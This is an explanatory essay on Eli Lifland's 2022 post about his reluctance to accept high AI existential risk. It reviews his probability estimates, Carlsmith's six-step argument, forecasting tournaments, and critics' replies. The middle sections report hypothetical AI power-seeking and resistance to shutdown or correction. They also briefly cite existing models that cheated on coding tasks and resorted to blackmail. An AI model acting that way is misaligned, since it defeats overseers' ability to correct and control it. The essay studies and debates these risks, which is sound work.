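# Eli Lifland's 2022 post on hesitating to accept high near-term AI risk

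## What the post is and what Lifland believed when writing it

In July 2022 the forecaster Eli Lifland published *Reasons I've been hesitant about high levels of near-ish AI risk* on the Effective Altruism Forum and the blog Foxy Scout. He had come to think that AI might well cause a catastrophe within a few decades, but noticed that he was still reluctant to believe it. The post lists the sources of that reluctance and gives his verdict on each. Lifland concludes that AI is the largest known existential risk by a substantial margin, which is the view that had made him uncomfortable. An existential risk is a chance of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

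Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to find and do what helps others most, comparing causes by expected impact. In a comment under Lifland's September 2022 book review, *My take on What We Owe the Future*, Lifland recalled coming to EA in spring 2018, when a college class assigned *Doing Good Better*, an introduction by the philosopher William MacAskill. Lifland was initially drawn to the idea of earning money to save lives. At a first EA conference, in summer 2019, Lifland was surprised by how much attention AI received, and became wary after talking with someone very critical of that focus. Lifland's conviction then grew slowly over three years.

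Lifland is now better known as a co-author of *AI 2027*, the scenario discussed in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), but in 2022 was known for forecasting tournaments. In a *Personal forecasting retrospective* from the same month as the post, Lifland reported ranking ninth overall on Metaculus, a site that scores people's probability forecasts, and first overall on INFER, a similar platform. The Metaculus rank was partly due to volume, since Lifland had tried to answer nearly every question for about a year. Lifland also started the forecasting group Samotsvety with Nuño Sempere and Misha Yagudin. Samotsvety's *Team achievements* says the three won INFER's team ranking in 2020 and again in 2021, when they also beat the platform's professional forecasters. Lifland's results on AI were more ordinary (15th in a Metaculus tournament on AI progress and 70th of 146 in a contest on the platform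 Hypermind), and nobody has a track record on events many decades away.

The post came out during the EA Forum's *Criticism and Red Teaming Contest*, which offered $100,000 in prizes for writing that critically examined EA's ideas or work. "Red teaming" means building the strongest reasonable case against something. The organisers told writers that they could check an idea, find it sound and still win (Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad, 2022, *Announcing a contest*).

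### How near and how high

A credence is how probable a person thinks a claim is, from 0 to 100%. AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. The level Lifland mostly used in 2022 was transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

Lifland defined the title's "near-ish" as a more than 50% chance of TAI or something similar within 30 years, and "high" as a more than 15% chance of existential catastrophe this century. These figures were moderate among people who worried about AI. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 above 77%, and the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put it at 65%. MacAskill gave 3% for an AI takeover this century. The careers charity 80,000 Hours ranked AI first among the world's problems, and late that summer it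 published a profile of the subject that was its longest yet, according to the newsletter Future Matters (2022).

One reader found it unclear which views the post was about, because much of the text seemed to address the most alarmed people, such as MIRI's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, while the thresholds described a milder position. Lifland conceded the point and explained that the hesitation applied to any view at least as worrying as those of Holden Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of EA work. Karnofsky's and Cotra's views were already enough to make AI the most important cause, an implication Lifland had found hard to accept.

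By then, Lifland's estimates were above both thresholds. In the retrospective, he gave a 50% chance of TAI by about 2050 and guessed that the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 would come out between 20 and 60%. He therefore wrote about his doubts when his stated estimates of the risk were already high.

### The sorting test

Lifland calls a reason for hesitating justified if it "should affect my credence in AI risk levels, timelines, etc.", and unjustified otherwise. Lifland wanted children and found it hard to accept that AI would be their most likely cause of early death. This reason is unjustified because wanting children has no influence on what AI will do. Another reason is that many intelligent people think the worry is mistaken. This is potentially justified because their disagreement may be a sign of an error somewhere.

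The test concerns only evidence, so a reason can fail it and still matter a great deal to the person who has it, or to a decision such as whether to start a family. Lifland called the verdicts very tentative and could imagine changing several of them.

One weakness of the method is that the same person supplies the reasons and judges them. Someone who has mostly come to accept a belief can easily dismiss their remaining doubts as feelings. A complete review would also list motives for believing in high risk that have nothing to do with evidence, such as wanting the approval of friends in the movement. Lifland mentions such motives only briefly.

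### The argument the post ends on

After the inventory Lifland states the case that the hesitations would have to defeat. It has three steps:

1. People could in principle create AI more intelligent than themselves.
2. It is fairly likely that they will do so this century.
3. Creating agents more intelligent than humans would be a very big deal, and could turn out very well or very badly.

Lifland thinks these premises alone make AI an extremely important technology to pay attention to. The conclusion that AI is the biggest existential risk requires two further premises, both in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which Lifland had read.

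The orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. A very capable system might care only about proving theorems or about a company's share price, and becoming more capable would not by itself make it care about people. If the thesis is true, a sufficiently clever machine can't be relied on to work out what is right and then do it.

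Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals tend to want the same means. Whatever its task, a system has some reason to avoid being shut down before it finishes, and to gather power, because extra money or computing power helps with nearly any task. Combined with the orthogonality thesis, this leads to the worry that a highly capable AI could have goals its makers never intended and a motive to stop them from correcting it.

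Lifland argues in the post that the listed hesitations are too weak to overturn the case, but does not argue for any of these five claims. Lifland links to a version of the three-step argument by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith and only names the two extra premises, assuming that Forum readers know them.

Orthogonality means that an AI *could* have bad goals, and instrumental convergence means that it would then have a reason to seek power. Neither shows how hard alignment is, that is, building an AI with the goals its makers want. If alignment is easy, all five claims can be true and the risk still small. Difficult alignment would not be enough to make the risk high either. One anonymous reviewer of Carlsmith's longer report on the subject gave a 90% chance of the necessary AI arriving by 2070 and an 80% chance of alignment being difficult, yet put the overall risk at 2%, because people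 would respond to the warning from early failures. The phrase "by a substantial margin" also requires a comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and the post has no figures for those.

### The estimates of September 2022

About six weeks later, Lifland gave numbers for the missing steps in a review of MacAskill's new book, *What We Owe the Future*. An endnote in the book gave a 3% chance of misaligned AI takeover, in which AI systems pursuing goals that people did not intend seize control from humanity. In the review, published on 1 September, Lifland called 3% too low and estimated a 35% chance of such a takeover by 2100 and an 80% chance of transformative AI by then.

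The 35% comes mainly from Carlsmith's report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. Carlsmith breaks the catastrophe into six steps, estimates the probability of each assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the probabilities. The steps concern "APS" systems, meaning AI that has advanced capabilities, makes and carries out plans, and understands the world well enough to gain power over people. On 30 September, Lifland also posted a separate review of the report to LessWrong, a forum with many of the same readers. The review gives estimates for Carlsmith's original date of 2070.

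| Step | Carlsmith, by 2070 | Lifland, by 2070 | Lifland, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Strong incentives exist to build and deploy them | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 90% |
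| Humanity permanently loses control | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **Product** | **5%** | **30%** | **35%** |

Carlsmith and Lifland give the same estimate for when the technology will arrive, but Lifland's estimate of the risk is about six times as high. Most of the gap arises because Lifland nearly doubles Carlsmith's figure for the difficulty of alignment and doubles the one for loss of control. On alignment, Lifland compares humanity to a child who has to hire an adult to run a company, and sees little in existing research that would make the problem easier. Lifland's main hope is that weaker AI could help with the research. On loss of control, Lifland thinks few systems would be strong enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but too weak to take control, though a dramatic early accident might alert people to the danger. By May 2022,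 Carlsmith had raised the overall risk estimate from 5% to above 10%.

Lifland also objected to how the report frames the question. Asking how a catastrophe could happen leads a reader to picture one dangerous system and how people might deal with it, but safety requires that *no* developer ever deploys such a system. Lifland suggested asking instead which stable states would make catastrophe very unlikely and how likely the world is to reach one, much as a board-game player thinks about winning positions. Under this framing, very high probabilities for some of the steps look less overconfident. Carlsmith agreed that such a state matters but resisted the wider framing, which would bring in human misuse of AI and risks unrelated to AI. Lifland put the probability of any existential catastrophe through AI by 2070 at 35 to 40%, including routes outside the six steps.

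The 35% estimate was rough, and Lifland could imagine ending up anywhere between 10% and 90% after more thought. The estimate first appeared as 40% because of an error in multiplying the six numbers.

The 80% estimate for TAI is less uncertain, with a range of 60 to 90%. Lifland started from Cotra's report on how much computation TAI might need. One of its scenarios assumes that developers would have to match all the computation done by every animal in evolutionary history, and even then Cotra found a 50% chance of TAI by 2100. Lifland treated this as a soft lower bound and went higher for two reasons. AI was already speeding up AI research a little, and among the people who had thought most about the question, many of those Lifland found most reasonable gave at least 67%.

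A week later, Lifland published Samotsvety's forecasts, which provide a check on his own judgement. Eleven members answered, including Lifland. Their combined probability of misaligned AI takeover by 2100 was 25%, provided no other catastrophe came first, and individual answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%. Lifland combined them by dropping the highest and lowest and taking the geometric mean of the remaining odds. This method gives more weight to answers near zero than a plain average does. For example, forecasts of 2% and 50% are odds of 1 to 49 and 1 to 1. The geometric mean of those odds is 1 to 7, or 12.5%, while the plain average of the forecasts is 26%.

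Since a group with many EA members might share EA's opinions, Lifland computed a second takeover figure for the five forecasters who had not been highly engaged in EA before they joined, and got 14%. These five gave TAI by 2100 a slightly higher probability than the whole group did (86% against 81%), so their lower takeover figure reflects less fear of the technology rather than doubt that it will arrive. However, five people is a very small sample, and several of them had become more involved in EA since joining. Their 14% is just under the threshold for "high" risk in Lifland's July post and more than four times MacAskill's 3%.

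## Reasons Lifland judged should not change the estimate

Six of the reasons Lifland gives in *Reasons I've been hesitant about high levels of near-ish AI risk* had made him more reluctant to believe in high risk, but he ruled them out because he thought they had no bearing on how dangerous AI is.

Lifland's first reason for hesitating was that he enjoys debate and playing devil's advocate. Agreeing with 80,000 Hours that AI was the most important problem felt boring, and developing an unusual view and persuading others of it would have been more fun. But an opinion isn't more likely to be true because it is fun to defend. Lifland adds that he thinks people in EA are talented, so he should expect their prevailing view to be more likely than a contrarian one before looking into either. Someone who suspects that EA's members mostly copied the view from each other could reject this argument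 for deference and still accept the first argument.

Lifland wanted to have children, but he had become more hesitant about it, both because of the danger from AI and because he would want to give them a lot of time during years that he expected to be very important for his work.

Lifland was also uncomfortable about what a focus on AI would mean for EA. He had gone vegan out of concern for animals and still felt strongly about the people and animals suffering now, so it made him a bit sad that work on AI safety might do much more good than helping them. He would have preferred talented people to spread across many causes. A varied movement seemed more fun to him, and a focus on AI feels weird to many people and could turn out to be badly mistaken. But EA had argued from the start that some causes do far more good than others, and he concluded that AI safety might simply be the most important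 one, however he felt about it.

Lifland also had mixed feelings about Eliezer Yudkowsky. He admired Yudkowsky in many ways, but found his writing drawn out and sometimes bombastic, and thought his beliefs about animal suffering were pretty crazy. None of this affects whether the arguments about AI are sound. Lifland treats Yudkowsky's forecasting record separately, as possible evidence.

### Experts who like AI too much and novices who know too little

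Lifland had been interested in machine learning before he heard of EA, so when he began to believe that AI was the most important cause, the conclusion seemed a little too convenient to him. He had the same suspicion about other people, since many who had decided that working on enjoyable maths was the best way to save the world loved maths.

Lifland became less worried that experts had a motive to believe in the danger when he noticed that he also doubted people with no background in AI, because they didn't know enough to judge it. If he had held to both objections, he would have doubted every advocate.

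An example shows what is wrong with this reasoning. Suppose someone puts the danger from AI at 40% after hearing that a stranger is worried about it. They would lower their credence to 30% if they learned that the stranger was an AI expert, and also if they learned that the stranger was a novice. Everyone is one or the other, so their credence should have been 30% before they learned which.

The worried people may still deserve less than full trust, because enthusiasts and outsiders are both less reliable than a well-informed person with no stake in the answer. But they are unreliable for different reasons, and neither a love of maths nor ignorance alone can explain why both groups are worried. This is probably why Lifland found it reassuring that the worried people included both Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, and most of the team at 80,000 Hours, who were novices. He would have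 been more concerned if nearly all of them had come from one group.

A commenter objected that everyone finds AI cool, including people who know little about it. The commenter added that AI safety offers novices a route into an AI career and a well-funded community, and they give up very little by joining. The same motive could therefore explain why both experts and novices believe in the danger, so finding both among the believers would no longer be reassuring. The commenter also doubted that novices know too little, since someone who has read all the books and forum posts on existential risk may understand the problem as well as an expert who has spent 15 years on machine learning.

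Lifland called this a fair point overall and added a link to it in the post. He wanted data on what share of people who work on AI safety for EA reasons would be working in AI anyway, and guessed 25% to 65% (an 80% confidence interval). He also thought that getting into the field was harder than the commenter suggested, and that most people who try it face substantial difficulties such as rejections and mental health struggles.

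The objection weakens Lifland's argument. But excitement about AI mainly explains why people want to work on it, and someone who loves the technology can build it. It is less clear why excitement would lead them to think that AI might kill everyone. Perhaps believing in the danger makes an enjoyable job morally urgent as well.

Lifland also links to Slate Star Codex's *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019), an essay by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. Alexander points out that anyone can name a bias toward either side of any question. People might favour colonies on the moon because they grew up on science fiction, or oppose them because they innately like forests and grasslands. People also tend to notice only the biases that work against them. When researchers showed partisans a deliberately neutral video about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, each side thought it favoured the other.

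Alexander's examples also show why it is hard to decide how much to trust an expert. If a plumber and a teacher debate a pay cut for teachers, the teacher has more at stake but also knows more about the subject. Alexander has no clear rule for whether to trust the teacher more or less as a result, and expects most people to pick whichever answer suits their side. Lifland had been switching between the two answers in much the same way, always against whoever was worried about AI.

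However, Alexander objects mainly to accusing *other people* of bias. He thinks it is fair to raise a bias if it is surprising or measurable, or if a less biased source is available, and that people should always look out for their own biases. He suspects himself of a bias against communism, because many of the communists he has met were nasty to him, so he tries to read good communist arguments. Lifland also began by suspecting himself, and the equivalent remedy is to seek out the best arguments against AI risk, which he recommends elsewhere in the post. Samotsvety's forecasts that September also partly measured the bias, since the members with weaker ties to EA gave a lower chance of AI takeover.

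### Why predicting doom earns no credit

Lifland is competitive and enjoys being able to say "I told you so". He noticed that a forecaster who predicts doom will never get to say it, and admired MIRI for accepting this. MIRI's researchers expected AI to arrive soon and then improve so fast that everyone would die with almost no time for anyone to admit the researchers had been right.

| | Humanity survives | Humanity dies out |
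|---|---|---|
| **Forecaster predicted doom** | Wrong in public | Right, but nobody is left to notice |
| **Forecaster predicted safety** | Right in public | Wrong, but nobody is left to notice |

The same problem arises in the scoring rules that forecasters use. One common rule, the Brier score, penalises a forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster believes that extinction is 35% likely and announces a probability *p*. The expected penalty is 0.35(1 − *p*)² + 0.65*p*². The forecaster minimises this by honestly announcing 35%. But after an extinction nobody would be around to apply the first penalty. That leaves only 0.65*p*², which the forecaster minimises by announcing 0%.

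The forecaster in this example still believes that extinction is 35% likely, whatever number they announce. Lifland was therefore right that the asymmetry is no reason to change his own credence. It may be a reason to read other people's forecasts differently, because someone who cares about their reputation might publish a lower number than they believe. Someone else might publish a higher one, because predicting doom can bring attention, donations and status long before anyone knows whether the prediction was right.

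A bet can also reward the pessimist if the optimist pays first. Two members of the EA Forum discussed such a bet in 2026, under a copy of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). The optimist, Vasco Grilo, would pay $1,000 immediately, and the pessimist would return a larger sum at the end of 2034 if money still mattered. The terms were hard to set because Grilo expected investments to grow by 7.5% a year and saw a 25% chance that the other person wouldn't pay. He would therefore need about 2.56 times his stake to break even, even if he were certain that AI would cause no catastrophe. The odds partly reflect trust and stock market returns, so they are a poor guide to what either person believes about AI.

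### Whether anyone can test a forecast of doom

Lifland says only that doomsaying can't be vindicated "to a first approximation". This is true of a sudden extinction, but if people lost control of AI gradually, many would live to see who had been right. People could also observe some of Carlsmith's six steps in advance, such as AI systems doing more than a trillion dollars of damage. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, suggests that long-run dangers may first appear in limited and less harmful forms. Early accidents would then earn the pessimists some credit, but they would also give people a chance to fix the problem, which would make the final catastrophe less likely. Lifland later made dated predictions in *AI 2027* that readers could grade.

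But a correct intermediate prediction supports the forecast of doom only if the optimists had predicted something else. If both sides expect AI to take over most programming by a certain year and it does, the result doesn't favor either side's forecast.

Barnett and his two co-founders at Mechanize, a company they hope will eventually automate all valuable work, make a related complaint about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares hold a much more extreme view than Lifland's. They argue that current training methods would give a superintelligent AI preferences very unlike human ones, and that it would kill everyone once it was powerful enough.

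Barnett and colleagues want to know what the theory implies about the weaker AI that millions of people already use and rarely catch plotting against them. They don't expect anyone to produce a hostile superintelligence as proof. Yudkowsky and Soares think a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because its makers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could be just as suspicious of a coworker who brings in homemade cookies, since a poisoner might do the same. They argue that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligence.

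The book's online appendix lists bad behaviour by existing models. One model regularly cheated on coding tasks, another resorted to blackmail, and the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues consider this behaviour recognisably human, so they don't see it as evidence of alien motives.

S.K. responds to Mechanize Work's essay passage by passage in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*. On testing, S.K. mainly replies that no existing model could take over or survive without people, so a model that wanted to would gain nothing by trying. S.K. is also not much reassured by the idea that AI has human motives, because humans have committed genocide. In the Forum discussion, another reader defended logical argument and said there were good reasons to expect some dangerous behaviour to appear only in very capable systems.

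If S.K. is right, the good behaviour of weak models can neither refute nor support Yudkowsky and Soares, because the competing theories disagree only about AIs strong enough to take over. People then have to rely on arguments about how training works and on experience with earlier technologies, and these rarely justify near certainty. The complaint therefore weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's case much more than Lifland's, since he was far less certain.

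Barnett and colleagues have some evidence for their optimism. OpenAI's models became far easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5, as the company found problems and patched them. The two sides disagree about whether this will keep working once an AI can resist being patched. Barnett and colleagues expect a long intermediate period in which AI can resist control in some situations but can't take over the world, and in which people can learn from failures. Yudkowsky and Soares think the methods must work the first time an AI is strong enough to take over.

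### What the sorting can miss

Some of the feelings that Lifland dismissed may have had good reasons behind them. His discomfort about EA included the thought that a focus on AI could be badly mistaken, and elsewhere in the post he treats people's poor understanding of AI as a potentially justified reason for doubt. The chance of such a mistake could also be a reason to keep people working on several causes, even if his credence in AI risk stayed the same. His dislike of Yudkowsky's style may have had a good reason behind it too. A bombastic writer can have a sound argument, but someone who sounds certain about very hard questions may be overconfident, and a reader may sense this before they can explain it.

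The other weakness is that all six reasons had kept Lifland's estimate low, so discarding them can only raise it. Lifland needed to scrutinize the motives for believing in high risk in the same way.

People find this easier to do to their opponents. In January 2026 Nick Laing, commenting on *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, found it hard to believe the essay was written in good faith, because its authors run Mechanize, a company that aims to speed up automation. Yarrow Bouchard replied that MIRI pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and would probably lose its funding if they decided the risk was low. Thomas Kwa thought these salaries were modest for the AI industry, and pointed out that Barnett could become a billionaire if Mechanize succeeds. Barnett agreed that he had more money at stake than Yudkowsky, but said he had formed his views before he planned to start a company.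 Yudkowsky mentioned a one-time gift of cryptocurrency, meant partly to leave him freer to change his mind.

None of this settles whether AI is dangerous. In *Why smart people make weak arguments*, May notes that the position of artists and intellectuals who criticise AI could either distort their understanding or sharpen it. The only way to find out is to look at their arguments.

Barnett also thinks that friends and colleagues influence people's views far more than money does. If so, the influence most worth checking in Lifland's case is that of a movement in which many people already ranked AI first. His love of contrarian positions, one of the feelings he decided to ignore, may have partly protected him from it. The only motive for believing in high risk that he examined was his early interest in machine learning, and he stopped worrying about it mainly because he had been just as suspicious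 of people who lacked that interest.

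## Reasons Lifland judged might change the estimate

Lifland left five other reasons open because each could be a sign that the case for high risk is mistaken. By the end of the post, he saw them as subjects for more research.

### Nobody can predict this well

Lifland titled one of these reasons "We have no idea what we're doing", and admitted this was hyperbole. AI safety specialists disagreed deeply about where AI was heading and which research would help. Forecasters of new technology are often too aggressive, and Lifland thought people would probably look back in 20 years and find much of the current work misguided.

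He replies that a forecaster who knows less about when TAI will arrive has to take both early and late arrival more seriously. Suppose the number of years from 2022 to TAI follows a lognormal distribution, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. If the median is 28 years, the median arrival date is 2050, roughly where Lifland had it. The chance that TAI arrives within *t* years is then Φ(ln(*t*/28)/σ), where Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a probability and σ is the curve's spread. A less confident forecaster uses a larger σ.

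| Chance that TAI arrives | σ = 0.6 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2036 | 12% | 24% |
| By 2052 | 55% | 53% |
| After 2100 | 4% | 15% |

The larger spread doubles the chance of TAI within 14 years and more than triples the chance that it arrives after 2100. It hardly changes the chance of TAI within 30 years, which was Lifland's test for "near-ish". His own forecast, a median of 2050 and an 80% chance by 2100, implies an even larger spread of about 1.2 on this curve.

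The example keeps the median fixed, but a sceptic could dispute the median itself. If people usually predict new technology too early, the median should move later and the curve should widen. Sempere, Lifland's colleague at Samotsvety, thinks unforeseen events would mostly delay AI, because a pandemic or a nuclear war could disrupt supply chains.

Sempere's larger worry is long arguments built from imperfect concepts. He compares them to the case for taxing only the value of land. The supply of land is fixed, so in theory the tax shouldn't distort anyone's decisions, but someone has to measure what the land is worth, and that may introduce inefficiency. Many of the arguments about AI that Sempere had absorbed came from people picturing systems quite unlike today's, and he isn't sure which still apply.

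He therefore separates the probability an argument gives from the probability a person should end up with. Lifland later adjusted his own timelines in this way. Suppose Carlsmith's six steps give a 35% risk, but there is a 30% chance that the steps don't fit the AI people will really build, in which case the risk is only 5%. The final estimate is 0.7 × 35% + 0.3 × 5%, or 26%. The uncertainty does lower the estimate here, because the person making it thinks the danger is smaller if the argument fails.

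Lifland also thought that ignorance could be a reason to do more work on AI, since somebody has to figure out what would help. He wanted much of that work to consist of trying things.

### People who never looked at the arguments

Many intelligent people think the worry about AI is misguided, though most of them have never studied it. Lifland quotes an essay by the economist Philip Trammell, *But have they engaged with the arguments?*, which explains why it would be a mistake to ignore them for that reason.

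Suppose 1,000 people hear a summary of the case for AI risk. Of these, 900 find it implausible and stop there, while the other 100 read on and 90 of them come to accept it. Only 9% of those who heard the summary accept the case, but a survey of people who know the arguments would find 90% agreement, and nearly all the sceptics would be people who had never engaged with them. The 900 made a judgement when they chose not to read on, and Trammell thinks that judgement is evidence. If there are enough such people, an expert may have to defer to them even when their objections sound insane.

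Sempere quotes a similar argument from a discussion among Samotsvety's forecasters. Christian apologists can answer all the common objections to their faith, partly because few atheists make a career of replying to them. Similarly, a neuroscientist who finds AI risk absurd will probably not spend years refuting it. A specialist would rebut their offhand objections, but a case they had developed over years might hold up much better. The forecaster who made this argument added that defenders of evolution also had an answer to everything creationists said, so a view isn't false just because its supporters produce most of the arguments.

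This is a problem for Lifland's September estimate of TAI because it relied partly on the views of people who had thought hard about the question, and those are the people who kept reading.

Lifland took the concern seriously and recommended seeking out sceptics, including AI researchers and people within EA. But he also wrote that "at a certain point you need to take a stand". He thought people who want to have a big impact have to be willing to follow arguments that many reasonable people dispute, and to accept that they may be badly mistaken.

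That is a good reason to act on a belief, but it doesn't determine how strongly Lifland should hold it. A founder can give a new company a 10% chance of success and still start it. Lifland could likewise have lowered his estimate of the risk because of the disagreement and kept working on AI.

How far Lifland should have lowered his estimate depends on how he combined the opinions. Suppose the people he trusts put the risk at 40%, outsiders put it at 2%, and he gives the two sides equal weight. The simple average is 21%, which is above his 15% threshold for "high" risk. Samotsvety's method, the geometric mean of the odds, gives about 10%, which is below it. If he counted nine outsiders for every insider, as Trammell's point about numbers might suggest, the simple average would be about 6% and Samotsvety's method would give about 3%.

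Trammell later proposed a way to decide when members of EA should trust each other more than they trust outsiders. *Ingroup deference* starts from Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem. If two people start with the same beliefs, update them rationally and know this about each other, they can't go on disagreeing once both know whose probability is higher. A lasting public disagreement therefore needs an explanation. Trammell suggests looking at how the group came to its view. There is reason to move towards the group if its members began with ordinary opinions and changed them because of research, and towards everyone else if the members' opinions were unusual from the beginning.

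Lifland changed his own mind slowly, which fits the more favourable description. But Sempere notes that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often become more worried about AI. He suspects social pressure is the cause, and someone slowly giving in to their friends may feel much as if they were learning.

### What happened when the two sides argued

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters" with very different views tried to persuade each other. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. Participants refined their forecasts over four stages, partly in teams, and could win prizes for good explanations. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organisers scored the long-range questions by how well each person predicted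 the other participants' answers.

According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, the superforecasters' median probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%. For AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the superforecasters' median was 2.13% and the experts' was 12%. After months of discussion, the experts' median for extinction was still about eight times as high as the superforecasters'.

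These numbers aren't directly comparable with Lifland's 35% for AI takeover. The tournament counted extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors, but AI could take permanent control while leaving billions of people alive. Some teams argued that an AI would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places, but that doesn't make takeover less likely if the AI can rule without killing them.

The superforecasters were sceptical about the danger of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as well as its timing. In a follow-up survey, they raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to only 1% when asked to assume AGI by 2070, meaning cheap AI that could fully replace human labour. Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers also tended to give lower estimates of risk. That would favour the sceptics if the skill carries over to predicting AI, but the superforecasters'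 advantage came from predicting the answers of other superforecasters, a small group who talk to each other a lot.

The tournament also compared AI with other dangers, which Lifland's post does not do. The superforecasters thought extinction from AI was about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons, and that extinction from pathogens was less likely still. They therefore agreed with Lifland's ranking but not with his estimate of the risk. But for disasters that kill a tenth of humanity, they ranked nuclear weapons first, at 4%. Both groups gave AI the largest share when they divided an imaginary extra $10,000 among the risks.

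Sempere put the chance of doom at around 10%, between the tournament's estimate and Lifland's. He gave about a 40% chance that advanced power-seeking AI would be possible and affordable by 2070, compared with Lifland's 65%. He thought estimates of 70 or 80% were probably incorrect, but his objections are weaker against an estimate of 35%.

### What AI's test scores show

Some critics have since done the sustained work that Sempere found missing. In 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, but only after decades. Kapoor debated Lifland the same year.

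Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until their owners redesigned them around production lines. Safety concerns slow adoption further. A commercial tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which wasn't available at the time a prediction was needed.

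They also distrust benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems. GPT-4 reportedly outscored 90% of people taking the bar exam, but lawyers spend little of their time answering exam questions. Forecasters have the same problem, because they need questions with clear answers. On Metaculus, they gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question defined parity as performance on exams in maths, physics and computer science.

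Lifland is more worried about a route that avoids many of these obstacles. In *AI 2027*, AI companies use AI to speed up their own research, which they can do without waiting for hospitals or law firms to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that even very fast progress in methods wouldn't change their conclusion, because they think AI's dangers come mainly from its deployment. So they and Lifland disagree about whether an AI could become dangerous while few people outside the company that built it were using it. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome but give no probabilities, so someone could agree with them about that outcome and still see a substantial chance of catastrophe.

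Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, has publicly argued that AGI is decades away, while Lifland's median in 2025 was around 2031. Epoch AI explained in its analysis of a 2025 forecasting survey that a crucial difference between them is how informative they think benchmark scores are about progress towards AGI. They could still agree on how fast the scores will rise.

The survey's 421 participants predicted several test scores very well. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, was 40%, and the best result by the end of the year was 40.7%. But people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well overall as people who expected them later, so accurate forecasts of test scores couldn't show whether Lifland or Erdil was right.

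Revenue is better evidence, because customers pay for what they find useful. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, nearly five times that of a year earlier. Such rapid growth is hard to reconcile with slow adoption, but it is weaker evidence about whether AI can take over AI research, which Lifland's short timelines depended on.

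### Stories that sound like religion

Lifland also worried that AI risk resembled a religious prophecy, in which AI is coming soon and will bring either utopia or death, depending on what people do now. He linked to a post that was most likely Ryan Briggs's *The AI messiah* (2022). Briggs imagines a man who announces that God may arrive in 20 years, or in 200, and that everyone will die unless they prepare. Many people have made such claims and all have been wrong so far, so Briggs gives arguments of this form almost no weight. Surveys of experts don't persuade him either, because believers have always had their own experts.

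Commenters replied that the answer depends on which earlier claims one compares AI with. A physicist warning about atomic weapons in 1942 would have sounded much like Briggs's prophet, as would an Aztec scout who rightly raised the alarm in 1519 about strangers in giant boats.

Another commenter accepted the resemblance but suggested that people may be fitting a real danger to a familiar story about a single godlike being, and neglecting the possibility that many AI systems gradually take over the economy. If so, this would change which disasters people prepare for more than it would change the total risk.

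Lifland found the replies generally convincing. He pointed out that successful startups can also look like cults, and thought people eventually have to judge the arguments themselves. The resemblance should still make him a little less impressed by the number of believers, because a story that has attracted followers for centuries would probably attract some even if it were false.

### Yudkowsky's earlier predictions

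Yudkowsky had done more than almost anyone to develop and spread the argument for AI risk, and in 2022 he was writing as though doom were virtually certain. Lifland thought Yudkowsky's past overconfidence about technology was a reason to trust his specific forecasts a little less. Lifland linked to a fuller discussion, probably Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022).

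Ben Garfinkel collected some of Yudkowsky's worst predictions. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest and thought it would lead to human extinction by default. In 2001 he thought his own small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he pictured a few programmers in a basement creating an AI that rewrote its own code and needed little computing power. He thought it at least plausible that economic output could then grow by a factor of 10²⁰ in not much more than a week. Hanson put more emphasis on computing power and data, and developments since then have fit his view better.

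Garfinkel deliberately chose bad predictions by Yudkowsky and said that a full list would look better. After a long discussion, he conceded that he had not done enough to support his main claim, that people should defer to Yudkowsky no more than to other established researchers. He still thought the examples showed a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

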